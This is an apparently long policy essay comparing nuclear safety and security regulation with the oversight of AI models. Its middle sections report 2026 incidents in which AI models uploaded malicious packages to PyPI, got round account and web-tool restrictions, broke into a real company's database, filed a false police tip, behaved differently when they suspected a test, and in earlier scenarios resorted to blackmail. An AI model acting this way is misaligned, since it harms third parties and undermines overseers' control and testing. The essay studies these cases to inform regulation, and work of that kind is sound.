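Under a similar arrangement, the government in the worked example would decide whether companies had to resist the attack costing 1,000. If they did, the company would have to buy fix B even if the chance of attack was only 5 percent. If they didn't, the company could choose fix A, and the government would have accepted the main responsibility for stopping the attack. Either way, someone with access to intelligence would have made the decision openly, instead of leaving it to whichever rule the company's analysts preferred.

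The method depends on the quality of the threat assessment. The IAEA warns that protection designed only for known threats might fail against future ones, and recommends reviewing the threat description when threats change. The method also requires skilled staff at both the regulator and the plant. For less dangerous materials, a regulator can assess the threat on its own and simply tell operators which protective measures to install.

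### How one approach can lead a body to neglect the other task

Qi and colleagues compare AI safety and AI security by what each protects, whether it assumes an adversary, how it frames the problem, and how governments and courts treat it. They argue that conflating the two can leave either one neglected.

Safety suffers if a body judges every measure by whether a determined attacker could defeat it. Security researchers often dismiss a defence once someone finds one attack that gets past it. That is reasonable for stopping attackers, but the same defence may prevent many accidents. Qi and colleagues cite an earlier image recognition study by Hendrycks and Dietterich, which found that a defence attackers could bypass still made a model considerably more reliable on images with ordinary distortions. A body that considered only attackers might have rejected that defence, just as the worst-case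 rule rejects fix A.

Security suffers if a body considers only ordinary use, because it may overlook how a capable adversary could use the system to cause large-scale harm. As evidence, Qi and colleagues counted words in Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 model. "Safety" appeared 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five uses was in a discussion of AI security. They found a similar imbalance in other model reports of the period.

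The count is weak evidence of neglect, even for 2023, because a report can discuss attacks using other words, such as "jailbreak" or "adversarial", and a long discussion does not prove that a company did much work. The count is also mainly of historical interest now, because by 2026 developers were adding safeguards against help with biological weapons and testing their models' hacking skills. They were clearly paying attention to deliberate harm, but they may not have had the balance right. Readers can judge that balance better by comparing the tests in recent system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and risks, than by comparing the vocabulary. A balanced card would include both the failure rate in ordinary use and the results of a serious attempt to defeat the safeguards.

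Medical devices provide better evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues report that Congress followed with legislation in 2022. The general duty to manage risk had left a gap in security that officials considered serious enough to fix. The case does not favour separate regulators, though, since the safety regulator issued the guidance.

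Legal liability might also give companies a stronger financial reason to prevent ordinary failures than to resist determined attackers. Under US law, a company that had no safeguards could be liable if its model failed and caused harm. If a company had followed best practice and a user deliberately got around its safeguards, a court might decide that the user's action broke the link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues stress that the law is unsettled.

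These arguments support using both methods, but they do not show that each method needs its own organisation. Qi and colleagues themselves want risk managers to consider both perspectives explicitly. A joint body could do this, but it would need to watch for staff focusing on whichever result their managers measured.

### Where the methods cross over

The contrast between average and worst-case reasoning is less sharp in practice than in the formulas. In 2010 the IAEA's safety advisers wrote that security specialists rarely used probabilistic techniques because these were hard to apply. By 2023 its safety and security advisers saw elements of probabilistic assessment becoming useful in security and called for more work on combining the two kinds of assessment.

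Security planners can use a reactor's safety assessment even if they do not trust its probabilities. The assessment identifies combinations of failures that would damage the reactor, whether wear or sabotage causes them. Planners can then put the relevant equipment in what the IAEA's advisers call "vital areas", with extra barriers and access controls.

Some safety rules also help security directly. Designers must make sure that a plant's safety systems still work if one set of equipment fails. The IAEA's safety advisers point out that an attacker then has to disable several targets to cause a release, though the backups are still not as reliable against an attacker as against random faults.

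AI developers have borrowed in the other direction, using the security method of red-teaming for safety. Testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as an attacker would. The faults they find can matter even without an attacker, because a system that handles a million requests a day will produce a one-in-a-million fault about once a day.

Adversarial training goes further and combines the two formulas. For each training example *x*, the developer searches for the small change *δ* that would cause the model the most trouble, and then adjusts the model's weights, *θ*, to cope with it:

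> choose *θ* to minimise the average, over all examples *x*, of max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*), taken over every permitted change *δ*

Qi and colleagues present adversarial training as a classic security method, yet part of its formula is an expected loss, because the developer takes the worst case for each example and then averages across examples. The developer also has to decide which changes to the examples to permit, much as a government decides which attackers to include in a design basis threat.

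Combining the methods does not remove the conflict between their aims. Lin and colleagues warn that aggressive adversarial training, meant to make a model harder to attack, might make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs, and so worse for most of its users. But they expect some techniques that make a model more robust in general to help with both safety and security.

### Which differences remain?

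The most important remaining difference is that a defence can change an attacker's behaviour. When an operator protects one target, an attacker may well switch to an unprotected one, whereas a pump does not become more likely to fail because the operator has protected something else. Analysts can still use probabilities for attacks, provided they re-estimate them each time the defences change.

Test results also mean different things in the two fields. A safeguard that fails on one request in 1,000 may be acceptable for ordinary users if each failure does little harm. But an attacker can keep trying, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent after 1,000 attempts and 90 percent after 2,300. A security team would therefore need to know how many attempts an attacker could make before someone noticed. Blocking accounts after repeated attempts could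 greatly improve security while hardly changing the accident rate.

Past experience is a better guide to accidents than to attacks. If a type of valve has run for ten years at many plants without failing, engineers have evidence that it is reliable. Ten years without an attack may mean only that nobody tried, and an attacker with a new technique could make the earlier record irrelevant. Accident records can also mislead when a design changes or the events are very rare, but operators can at least add to those records through normal operation.

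Finally, safety and security differ in who has the relevant information. An operator usually knows its equipment best, which is a good reason for it to derive the design basis accident, while the government has the intelligence about attackers. The same division would make sense for AI, because a company can study its model's ordinary failures but may not know which foreign intelligence services want to steal the weights.

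The same analysts can work on both problems despite these differences. But a joint body should ask for the expected loss and the worst credible loss separately, because a single combined score would hide the choice between fix A and fix B. The differences also rest on the assumption that only people search for weak points. If a model worked against its overseers, it could search for them too, and its failures would no longer behave like ordinary accidents.

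## Does the nuclear comparison hold for AI alignment?

The nuclear comparison holds only partly for alignment, because a reactor can fail but does not plan. A misaligned model could cause harm without any malicious person involved, and still choose its actions to get around whatever blocks it. It therefore meets the usual tests for both a safety problem, because no person intended harm, and a security problem, because it adapts as an opponent would. Nuclear guidance has no category for this, although its treatment of disloyal employees comes close. The general objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology mostly concern arms control, and only some affect how a regulator should organise its work.

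### A failure that adapts

To plan, in this sense, a system only has to select actions that lead to some result and change them when they fail. It does not need to be conscious or hostile. One of four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 fits this description. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

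The model set out to upload malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python programs. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

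Unlike a broken pump, the model tried other methods when it met an obstacle, which makes ordinary accident statistics a poor guide to what it will do next. But the case is not evidence that the model was hiding a goal from its overseers, the kind of misalignment people fear most. Anthropic found that the models in all four incidents were still trying to complete the exercises they had been given, and it found no attempts to conceal evidence or evade oversight.

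### Three ways to classify a misaligned model

The simplest position treats alignment as part of safety. Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives alongside software bugs and design errors as causes of safety failures. They define a security problem as one that involves something worth protecting, a weakness in the system and an intentional adversary, and all their examples of adversaries are people or organisations. Qi and colleagues also put "uncontrolled rogue AIs" under safety, because the harm falls on the outside world.

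This position agrees with the nuclear definitions, but it can lead a body to choose the wrong methods. Lin and colleagues describe AI safety as avoiding harm in "non-adversarial environments", but a model that works around its restrictions makes its environment adversarial. A safety team can correct for this by assuming an adversary. Qi and colleagues observed in 2024 that safety researchers were increasingly doing so, particularly in work on existential risk.

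A second position treats the model as an insider, like an employee who already has access to a company's systems. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), proposed that companies treat advanced models this way, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. Companies already limit what powerful employees can access and record what they do. Nadella wants similar controls on models, placed outside the model, following a principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanism that enforces its permissions. He also wants an authorised person to always be able to stop a model mid-task.

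The essay begins its proposal with the words "Setting aside the hard problem of alignment". Nadella was therefore recommending what companies should do while alignment remains unsolved, and did not claim that containment would solve it.

Others have applied the comparison directly to misalignment. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* argues that misaligned models inside US government agencies could pose a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff. It uses an official American definition of insider risk that covers people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". This makes the comparison easier because nobody has to prove that a model intended harm, but it also makes the category broad enough to include both a careless clerk and a spy. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, uses the narrower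 idea of a person who betrays trust, but still finds that some methods for managing human insiders work for AI.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models fits the insider position less neatly. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document intended to keep people in control and to guide model development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This priority on human control resembles the rules for a powerful employee. But Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI's chief executive, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models. Using it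 to shape how those models behave would be alignment work. Microsoft seems to want both trustworthy models and controls that do not depend on trust.

The third position treats alignment as a discipline of its own. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who distinguishes alignment, system safety and security. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* separates the first two because even a well-aligned system can cause accidents. The distinction is conceptual, and an organisation could accept it without setting up three departments.

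### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and falsely indicated that it might have information about one of the cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The site's records show the tip marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them.

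Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts incidents of this kind into four groups. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal impact and described most of them as "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

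The Philadelphia case doesn't fit that description well. Submitting forms was close to what the model had been assigned to do, and the published facts include no obstacle it had to get around. Part of the fault lies in the design of the exercise, which ran on live websites. But the model also did something a sensible person with the same instructions would have refused to do, which is an alignment failure even if the model didn't outwit anyone.

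### Models that suspect a test

An emergency pump works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may behave differently when its situation looks like a test, which makes the test a poor guide to ordinary use. The model might behave better than usual because it predicts that someone will check, or worse because it infers that its actions have no real effects.

Anthropic's incidents involved a version of the second problem, since the models were on the real internet but mostly reasoned that they were not. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers gave individual pieces of the same evidence to separate copies of the model, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers also restarted the task from various points with clearer signs that the system was real,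 and the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

Two other models responded differently. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided that it was working in a full replica. It stopped attacking when it discovered its mistake, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

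Mythos 5 also showed a hint of the first problem. In follow-up questioning, it was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic cautions that the model's answers were inconsistent, so this is weak evidence of deliberate concealment.

The effect on measurement is clearer. When Anthropic rebuilt the scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models misbehaved about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent figure could greatly overstate how often they would misbehave on a real network. A regulator could not use that figure in a risk assessment the way a nuclear engineer uses a valve's failure rate.

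### What would each position lead a body to do?

| Position | After the false tip | When a model suspects a test | What it could leave undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is safety | Correct the exercise and the training, then count similar cases | Make the tests more realistic and repeat them | Checking whether the model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching |
| A misaligned model is an insider | Restrict web access and record every action | Rely on limits that hold whatever the model suspects | Finding out why the model behaves this way |
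| Alignment is a third discipline | Have different specialists examine the exercise and the model | Study the model's reasoning while security staff contain it | Deciding who is responsible for the whole problem |

The insider position is strongest when a model suspects a test, because disconnecting the network cable works whatever the model believes. Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the later cases, which included Philadelphia. But it can't protect the Philadelphia police by disconnecting its products too, because customers want AI agents that can fill in forms on real websites.

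Anthropic changed its classification of the incidents as it investigated. In July it called the first three closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed them to "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". In its September assessment, the company added that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. If the inquiry had ended in July, Anthropic would have corrected the network settings and probably missed the biased reasoning.

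A faulty network could not explain what happened in a British test, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Testing hacking skill is security work, but this test uncovered an alignment failure. That is a point in favour of joint bodies, provided that security staff pass such results to people who can investigate them.

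### Containment does not explain the cause

The insider comparison is weakest on where the behaviour comes from. An employer can vet and supervise staff but has little influence over the motives they arrive with, whereas a developer trains the model and can retrain it. Dismissing a disloyal employee also removes the problem, but shutting down one copy of a model probably does not, because the other copies have the same weights.

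Training can produce misalignment without an attacker or a malicious developer. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* describes a November 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers taught Claude to cheat on coding tasks and found that it became less honest in other areas. Security staff who found such a model lying could restrict its access. But they would have no particular reason to look at how it had learned to write code, so the next model might have the same fault.

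Research into causes has sometimes led to a remedy. Earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios. Anthropic traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to preserve itself, and changed its training. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on that test. Haiku 4.5 is also the model that filed the false tip, so fixing one kind of misbehaviour did not prevent another. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog have since found worrying behaviour in other simulated workplaces.

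The search for a cause can also fail. Anthropic examined its training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause, although additional alignment training reduced the problem. An overseer cannot leave a model unrestricted while researchers look for a cause they may never find. It also cannot rely on containment alone, because existing methods for monitoring and restricting models are imperfect and can be misled by a model's own reasoning.

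The most workable choice for an oversight body is to classify misalignment as a safety problem and, as a precaution, apply the restrictions it would place on an insider. The classification gives someone the job of finding the cause. Given Khlaaf's distinction, it would also be useful to have someone other than the alignment researchers examine the system around the model. In Philadelphia, that person might have asked why the exercise was using live police forms. The incident record could cover separately how the model got its access and why it used that access as it did, so that answering the first question would not end the investigation.

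### Which general objections matter here?

Critics of nuclear comparisons usually have weapons in mind. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works fall into four areas: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international agreements and domestic safety regulation. Only the last closely relates to how a regulator should divide its work.

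Hatz lists common objections to the comparison, including that AI is digital and hard to detect, that it has uses throughout the economy, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology are not closely similar. It can supply concepts, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, or show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but Hatz selected works that already used that history to draw lessons, so the review is a poor guide to how many experts reject the comparison altogether.

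The objection that AI is intangible is mainly about arms control. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the London policy institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that nuclear weapons require special materials, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces and governments can keep in short supply. Software spreads much more easily, so they conclude that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI. Those safeguards check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's work on accidents and sabotage at power plants is separate. Even if Afina and Lewis are right, a national AI body still has to decide whether its alignment and security staff should share a manager.

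They suggest the US Food and Drug Administration as a better model, but that agency also has to oversee both safety and security, so the question of how to keep the two distinct would remain.

The lack of a clear line between uses matters somewhat more. It complicates a treaty because the same model can serve a hospital or an army, and it makes a regulator's job much larger. A nuclear regulator has a list of licensed sites, while an AI body could be responsible for models in almost every industry. This does not determine whether alignment and security belong together, but a body with such a broad task has more work competing for the same staff, and alignment could lose out to more urgent work.

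Private development has the most direct effect on organisation. Private companies run nuclear plants too, but the government has its own intelligence about likely attackers. With a misaligned model, the likely opponent is the company's own product. The company holds the training records and logs, and the government has no intelligence of its own about what the model might do. Most of what is publicly known about the incidents at Anthropic comes from Anthropic, which also made the first, milder classification of them.

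A company has commercial reasons to describe a failure as a configuration error. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the four incidents. METR will have access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent. A public body would need a right to at least that much access to decide for itself whether an incident was a security lapse, an alignment failure or both.

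## What happens when safety needs openness and security needs secrecy?

When safety needs openness and security needs secrecy, whoever holds the information has to decide which need comes first. Publishing a weakness can help an attacker, but keeping it secret can leave people unprepared for an accident. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator learned in confidence about American emergency measures that might have limited the damage, but did not tell the plant's operator. Secrecy contributed to that failure, though the regulator's and operator's inaction contributed more. AI companies now make similar decisions about their own findings, and when they withheld findings in 2026, they did not always give security as the reason.

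### The nuclear rule and its exceptions

When engineers hear that a valve has stuck at another nuclear plant, they can check their own valves, so the IAEA's safety advisers made openness the general rule for safety in their 2010 report. For security, the general rule is to share details with only a small group of people, to keep them from anyone planning an attack. The advisers also worried that news of malicious acts might encourage imitators. *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), from WENRA, an association of European nuclear regulators, gives examples of what plants keep confidential, including the number of guards, how long armed help would take to arrive, and the attacks a plant has prepared for.

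Some safety information has to stay confidential too. A detailed probabilistic safety assessment, for example, could show an attacker which equipment to disable. Accidents can also reveal security weaknesses. When a pipe burst at Surry, key cards stopped opening doors, which suggested a way to lock operators out of rooms they might need. WENRA's regulators therefore want plants to record every event and to evaluate safety events for security weaknesses and vice versa.

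Secrecy about security has exceptions too. The 2010 advisers accepted that operators may have to release some general security information to keep the public adequately informed. In 2023 the IAEA's safety and security advisers added that explaining the general principles of physical protection would not weaken it and might deter attackers.

The 2023 advisers also found that people in nuclear security share too little information, which limits understanding of the threats and of how plants and governments respond to them, and so makes security less effective. They recommended releasing more non-sensitive material and having safety and security experts train each other. They offered no measurements or cases to support the finding, but it still carries some weight because some of the advisers were security specialists, who might have been expected to defend secrecy.

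The WENRA report is an example of how to share more. It is unclassified, but several of its recommendations are based on a German guideline marked "restricted". Readers learn, for instance, that a plant needs extra security measures wherever its safety design leaves a weakness, but not what the weaknesses are. A general lesson can often be separated from the sensitive details in this way, though in the best-known nuclear case the American regulator took seven years to do it.

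### A security order with a safety lesson

In February 2002, five months after the attacks of 11 September, the NRC ordered American nuclear plants to strengthen their security. Section B.5.b of the order required operators to be able to cool the reactor core and spent fuel pools, and to keep the containment working, even if fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the plant, for instance after an aircraft strike. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the Japanese government inquiry's final report on Fukushima, describes three phases of work. Plants had to prepare equipment and staff, then plan how to protect the fuel pools, and then do the same for the core and the containment.

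Many of the measures were simple. According to Asahi Shimbun's *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself*, guidance prepared in 2006 required plants to have portable batteries and containers of compressed air. It also required written procedures for operating vent valves and cooling systems by hand, and staff trained to follow them. An operator could use the same batteries and procedures whether a bomb, a fire or a flood had cut the power.

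But because the NRC had issued B.5.b as a security measure, it restricted access to its contents and at first did not disclose that the section existed. The dates below come from the government inquiry, except for the 2008 briefing, which Asahi Shimbun reported. NISA is the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, Japan's regulator at the time.

| Date | Event | Who learned of it then |
|---|---|---|
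| February 2002 | The NRC issues the order | US plants |
| February 2005 | NRC staff issue guidance on the first phase | US plants |
| March 2006 | A senior NISA official visits the NRC | NISA, in confidence |
| June 2006 | The NRC reveals that B.5.b exists | The public, but without the contents |
| December 2006 | The NRC approves industry guidance on the other two phases | The US industry |
| January 2007 | NISA obtains the material shown during the visit | NISA, in confidence |
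| 2008 | NRC staff brief NISA again | NISA, in confidence |
| March 2009 | The NRC adds similar requirements to its safety rules | The public |
| After March 2011 | The industry guidance becomes public | The public |

The 2009 rule is evidence that the NRC could publish the safety lesson without the rest of the security order. It could probably have done so earlier, because an attacker would learn very little about where to strike from a requirement to keep spare batteries.

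### What Japan's regulator knew and did

Accounts differ on how much the NRC told NISA. Asahi Shimbun reported that NISA admitted receiving detailed briefings on B.5.b in 2006 and 2008. The government inquiry describes the 2006 visit more narrowly, as an opportunity to learn how the United States was dealing with aircraft impacts. It adds that NISA did not have B.5.b itself, and that an agreement with the NRC required NISA to keep some of its other aircraft material confidential. Both accounts could be right if NRC staff explained the measures without handing over the order. The inquiry acknowledges that the confidentiality restrictions also limited its own investigation after the accident.

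Former NISA officials told Asahi Shimbun that the agency had looked at ways to introduce such measures in Japan. It told neither the power companies nor the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government body, because it did not see a total power failure as an imminent threat. In 2009 the NRC asked the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, to assess the impact of an aircraft collision. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) reports that its reactor safety manager asked NISA about this, but the company received no information.

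On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed destroyed most of its emergency power. Workers injected water from fire engines and connected temporary batteries to gauges and valves. TEPCO later wrote that these actions were very similar to what the American measures required. But its staff had to improvise them, partly by flashlight and with pages missing from the accident manual, and three reactors melted down.

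### What the inquiries concluded

An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012) that the accident "may have been preventable" if NISA had passed on the B.5.b measures and TEPCO had put them in place. The commission discussed this failure as part of the regulators' negative attitude to new knowledge from abroad. It blamed the accident as a whole on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

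TEPCO was more cautious about B.5.b, writing that the measures might have slowed the accident and reduced its severity somewhat. The company had an interest in playing down what preparation could have achieved, although it admitted in the same document that it might have avoided the accident by preparing better. Another reason for caution is that the tsunami washed away vehicles and heavy machinery, so portable equipment would have helped only if TEPCO had stored it out of the water's reach. The American measures were meant for fires and explosions, so a plant could have followed them without considering flooding.

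### Was secrecy or inaction to blame?

If the NRC had published everything in 2002, Japan would probably still have been slow to act, because its regulators and TEPCO did little about public warnings. One such warning was a 1999 flood at the Blayais plant in France, which led to improvements in Europe. TEPCO's staff also overlooked hints about the American measures in published reports from the US Congress, the NRC and an industry research institute. From March 2009 they could have read the new American safety rule.

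The IAEA's work on severe accidents was another open source available to Japan's regulators. In 2007 the agency circulated a draft guide that told countries to prepare for accidents caused by external events, such as earthquakes and floods. Japan's own measures covered only internal events, such as equipment failures. According to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a Japanese panel noticed the difference, but Japan did not mention it in its comments on the draft. In October 2008 the draft came up again at a meeting of the Nuclear Safety Commission, which reviewed some of NISA's work. Outside experts advised the commission to plan for external events, but it did not pursue the idea. Its chairman later explained that no new reactors were due and that staff were busy checking existing ones for earthquake safety.

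NISA could also have acted while keeping the secret. It could have told plants to buy batteries and compressed air, and to practise opening valves by hand, without mentioning aircraft or the United States. It had four years to do this after obtaining the NRC's material. The confidentiality agreement might have stopped it from passing on American documents, but the former officials did not give that as their reason for keeping quiet. A serving official cited a request from Washington only to explain why NISA could not give the newspaper details.

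Inaction, unlike secrecy, was therefore enough on its own to explain the failure, but secrecy made the inaction harder to detect. A TEPCO official told Asahi Shimbun that the company could have acted if it had received instructions about the equipment, but admitted that TEPCO had not treated severe accidents as urgent. University engineers and journalists could not ask NISA why it was ignoring measures they had never heard of. When only one agency has the information, its indifference can be enough to prevent action, whereas one persistent reader can raise the alarm if the information is public.

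Some of the silence in Japan had nothing to do with attackers. NISA's director-general told the government inquiry that it was hard to discuss severe accidents with local people who had heard for years that the plants were safe. TEPCO's staff feared that if they announced new risks, regulators and local communities would demand excessive changes or long shutdowns. An organisation with motives like these may find a security restriction convenient, even if someone else imposed it for good reasons.

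The number of regulators did not decide the outcome. The NRC oversees both safety and security, and it eventually turned its security order into a safety rule. A separate safety regulator might have pressed for publication sooner, but it would first have needed access to the order. The Japanese failure also happened inside a joint body, since NISA gave plants instructions on both safety and security. Japan had a second safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, but it could not check how NISA handled information that NISA had not shared.

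### Three AI cases from 2026

In the last three months of 2026, AI companies faced three decisions or disputes about information that bears on safety.

| Case | Who received the information | Who did not | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of faster progress at Anthropic | The evaluator METR | Other developers and the public | The pace of the field |
| Dismissals at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Rules on sensitive information |
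| Weaknesses in cryptography | The US government, which briefed Britain | The public and most researchers | Security |

### Anthropic's redactions

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and correct its faults. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could accelerate other developers.

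METR still said publicly that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration, but readers cannot check how METR reached its estimate. They have to trust METR, much as Japanese engineers had to trust NISA, although METR did publish its conclusion.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid speeding up the field, but they also protected its commercial advantage, because the developers who might speed up are its competitors. Both motives could be genuine, and outsiders cannot tell them apart from the redactions, which would be the same in either case. Anthropic did show the evidence to an evaluator that does not compete with it. This counts in its favour, because a company that wanted only to hide unwelcome findings would have had little reason to do so.

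The exceptions in the nuclear guidance do not cover this case, because they concern people who might attack a plant, and a rival developer is not an attacker. But if faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing a way to speed it up could do harm even if nobody intends it. This is a safety argument for secrecy, and it conflicts with the safety argument that governments need good evidence of how fast the technology is moving.

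A public joint body with a legal right to the full evidence could have judged whether each redaction was necessary. Two separate bodies could do the same if both had access, but an alignment body might need its security counterpart's permission to see the evidence. A joint body would probably be better at getting the evidence to the right specialists, but it might be no better at publishing it. Security staff are used to restricting information, and they have no special expertise in judging whether a research result would speed up the whole field.

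### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job.

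Parts of both accounts could be true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share the wrong document, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics. Outsiders can't judge between the accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. It is also unclear from the word "sensitive" whether the reason was security or commercial advantage, because the word could describe details useful to a hacker or test results that a competitor would like to see.

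It is also unclear whether METR gained any information it should not have had. A more lasting loss could follow if other employees become reluctant to speak to evaluators or to their own managers. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. They are a party to the dispute, but their concern resembles a 2024 warning by the IAEA's experts that suspicion can discourage staff from reporting mistakes.

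Clearer permission in advance might have prevented the dispute. Anthropic agreed that its employees could share confidential information for METR's investigation of the company's hacking incidents. Such a rule still needs limits, for instance on model weights, but researchers who stay within them do not have to guess what the company will tolerate.

Separate public bodies for safety and security would have an advantage over a joint one when researchers report safety concerns. A researcher who went to a joint body would risk its security staff treating the report as a leak. A separate safety body could receive the report in confidence, while the security body investigated any real leak without having to judge the safety concern. A joint body could keep such reports from its security staff, but researchers would have to trust it to do so. With either arrangement, a company could still dismiss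 people under its own rules unless the law protected what they had reported.

### The withheld cryptography

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public, named no algorithms, and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

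This case fits the nuclear exception best of the three. A method for attacking cryptography in current use resembles a detailed safety assessment of a working reactor, except that an attacker might be able to use the method remotely against many targets. A commercial motive is less likely than in the METR case, because two competitors made the announcement together and neither gained an obvious lead.

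The companies also gave the public a remedy, since an organisation can move to the newer standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Both companies brought forward their own moves to the first half of 2027. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their moves. By contrast, when the NRC revealed in 2006 that B.5.b existed, foreign plants learned nothing they could act on.

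Outside cryptographers could not examine the findings. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so the public does not have to rely on the companies' word alone. But organisations that cannot switch quickly still do not know whether their own systems are affected. The partial disclosure also allowed speculation. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard.

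Withholding the methods only gives organisations time to switch, and that time may be short. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third developer could well do the same, and it might not tell a government first.

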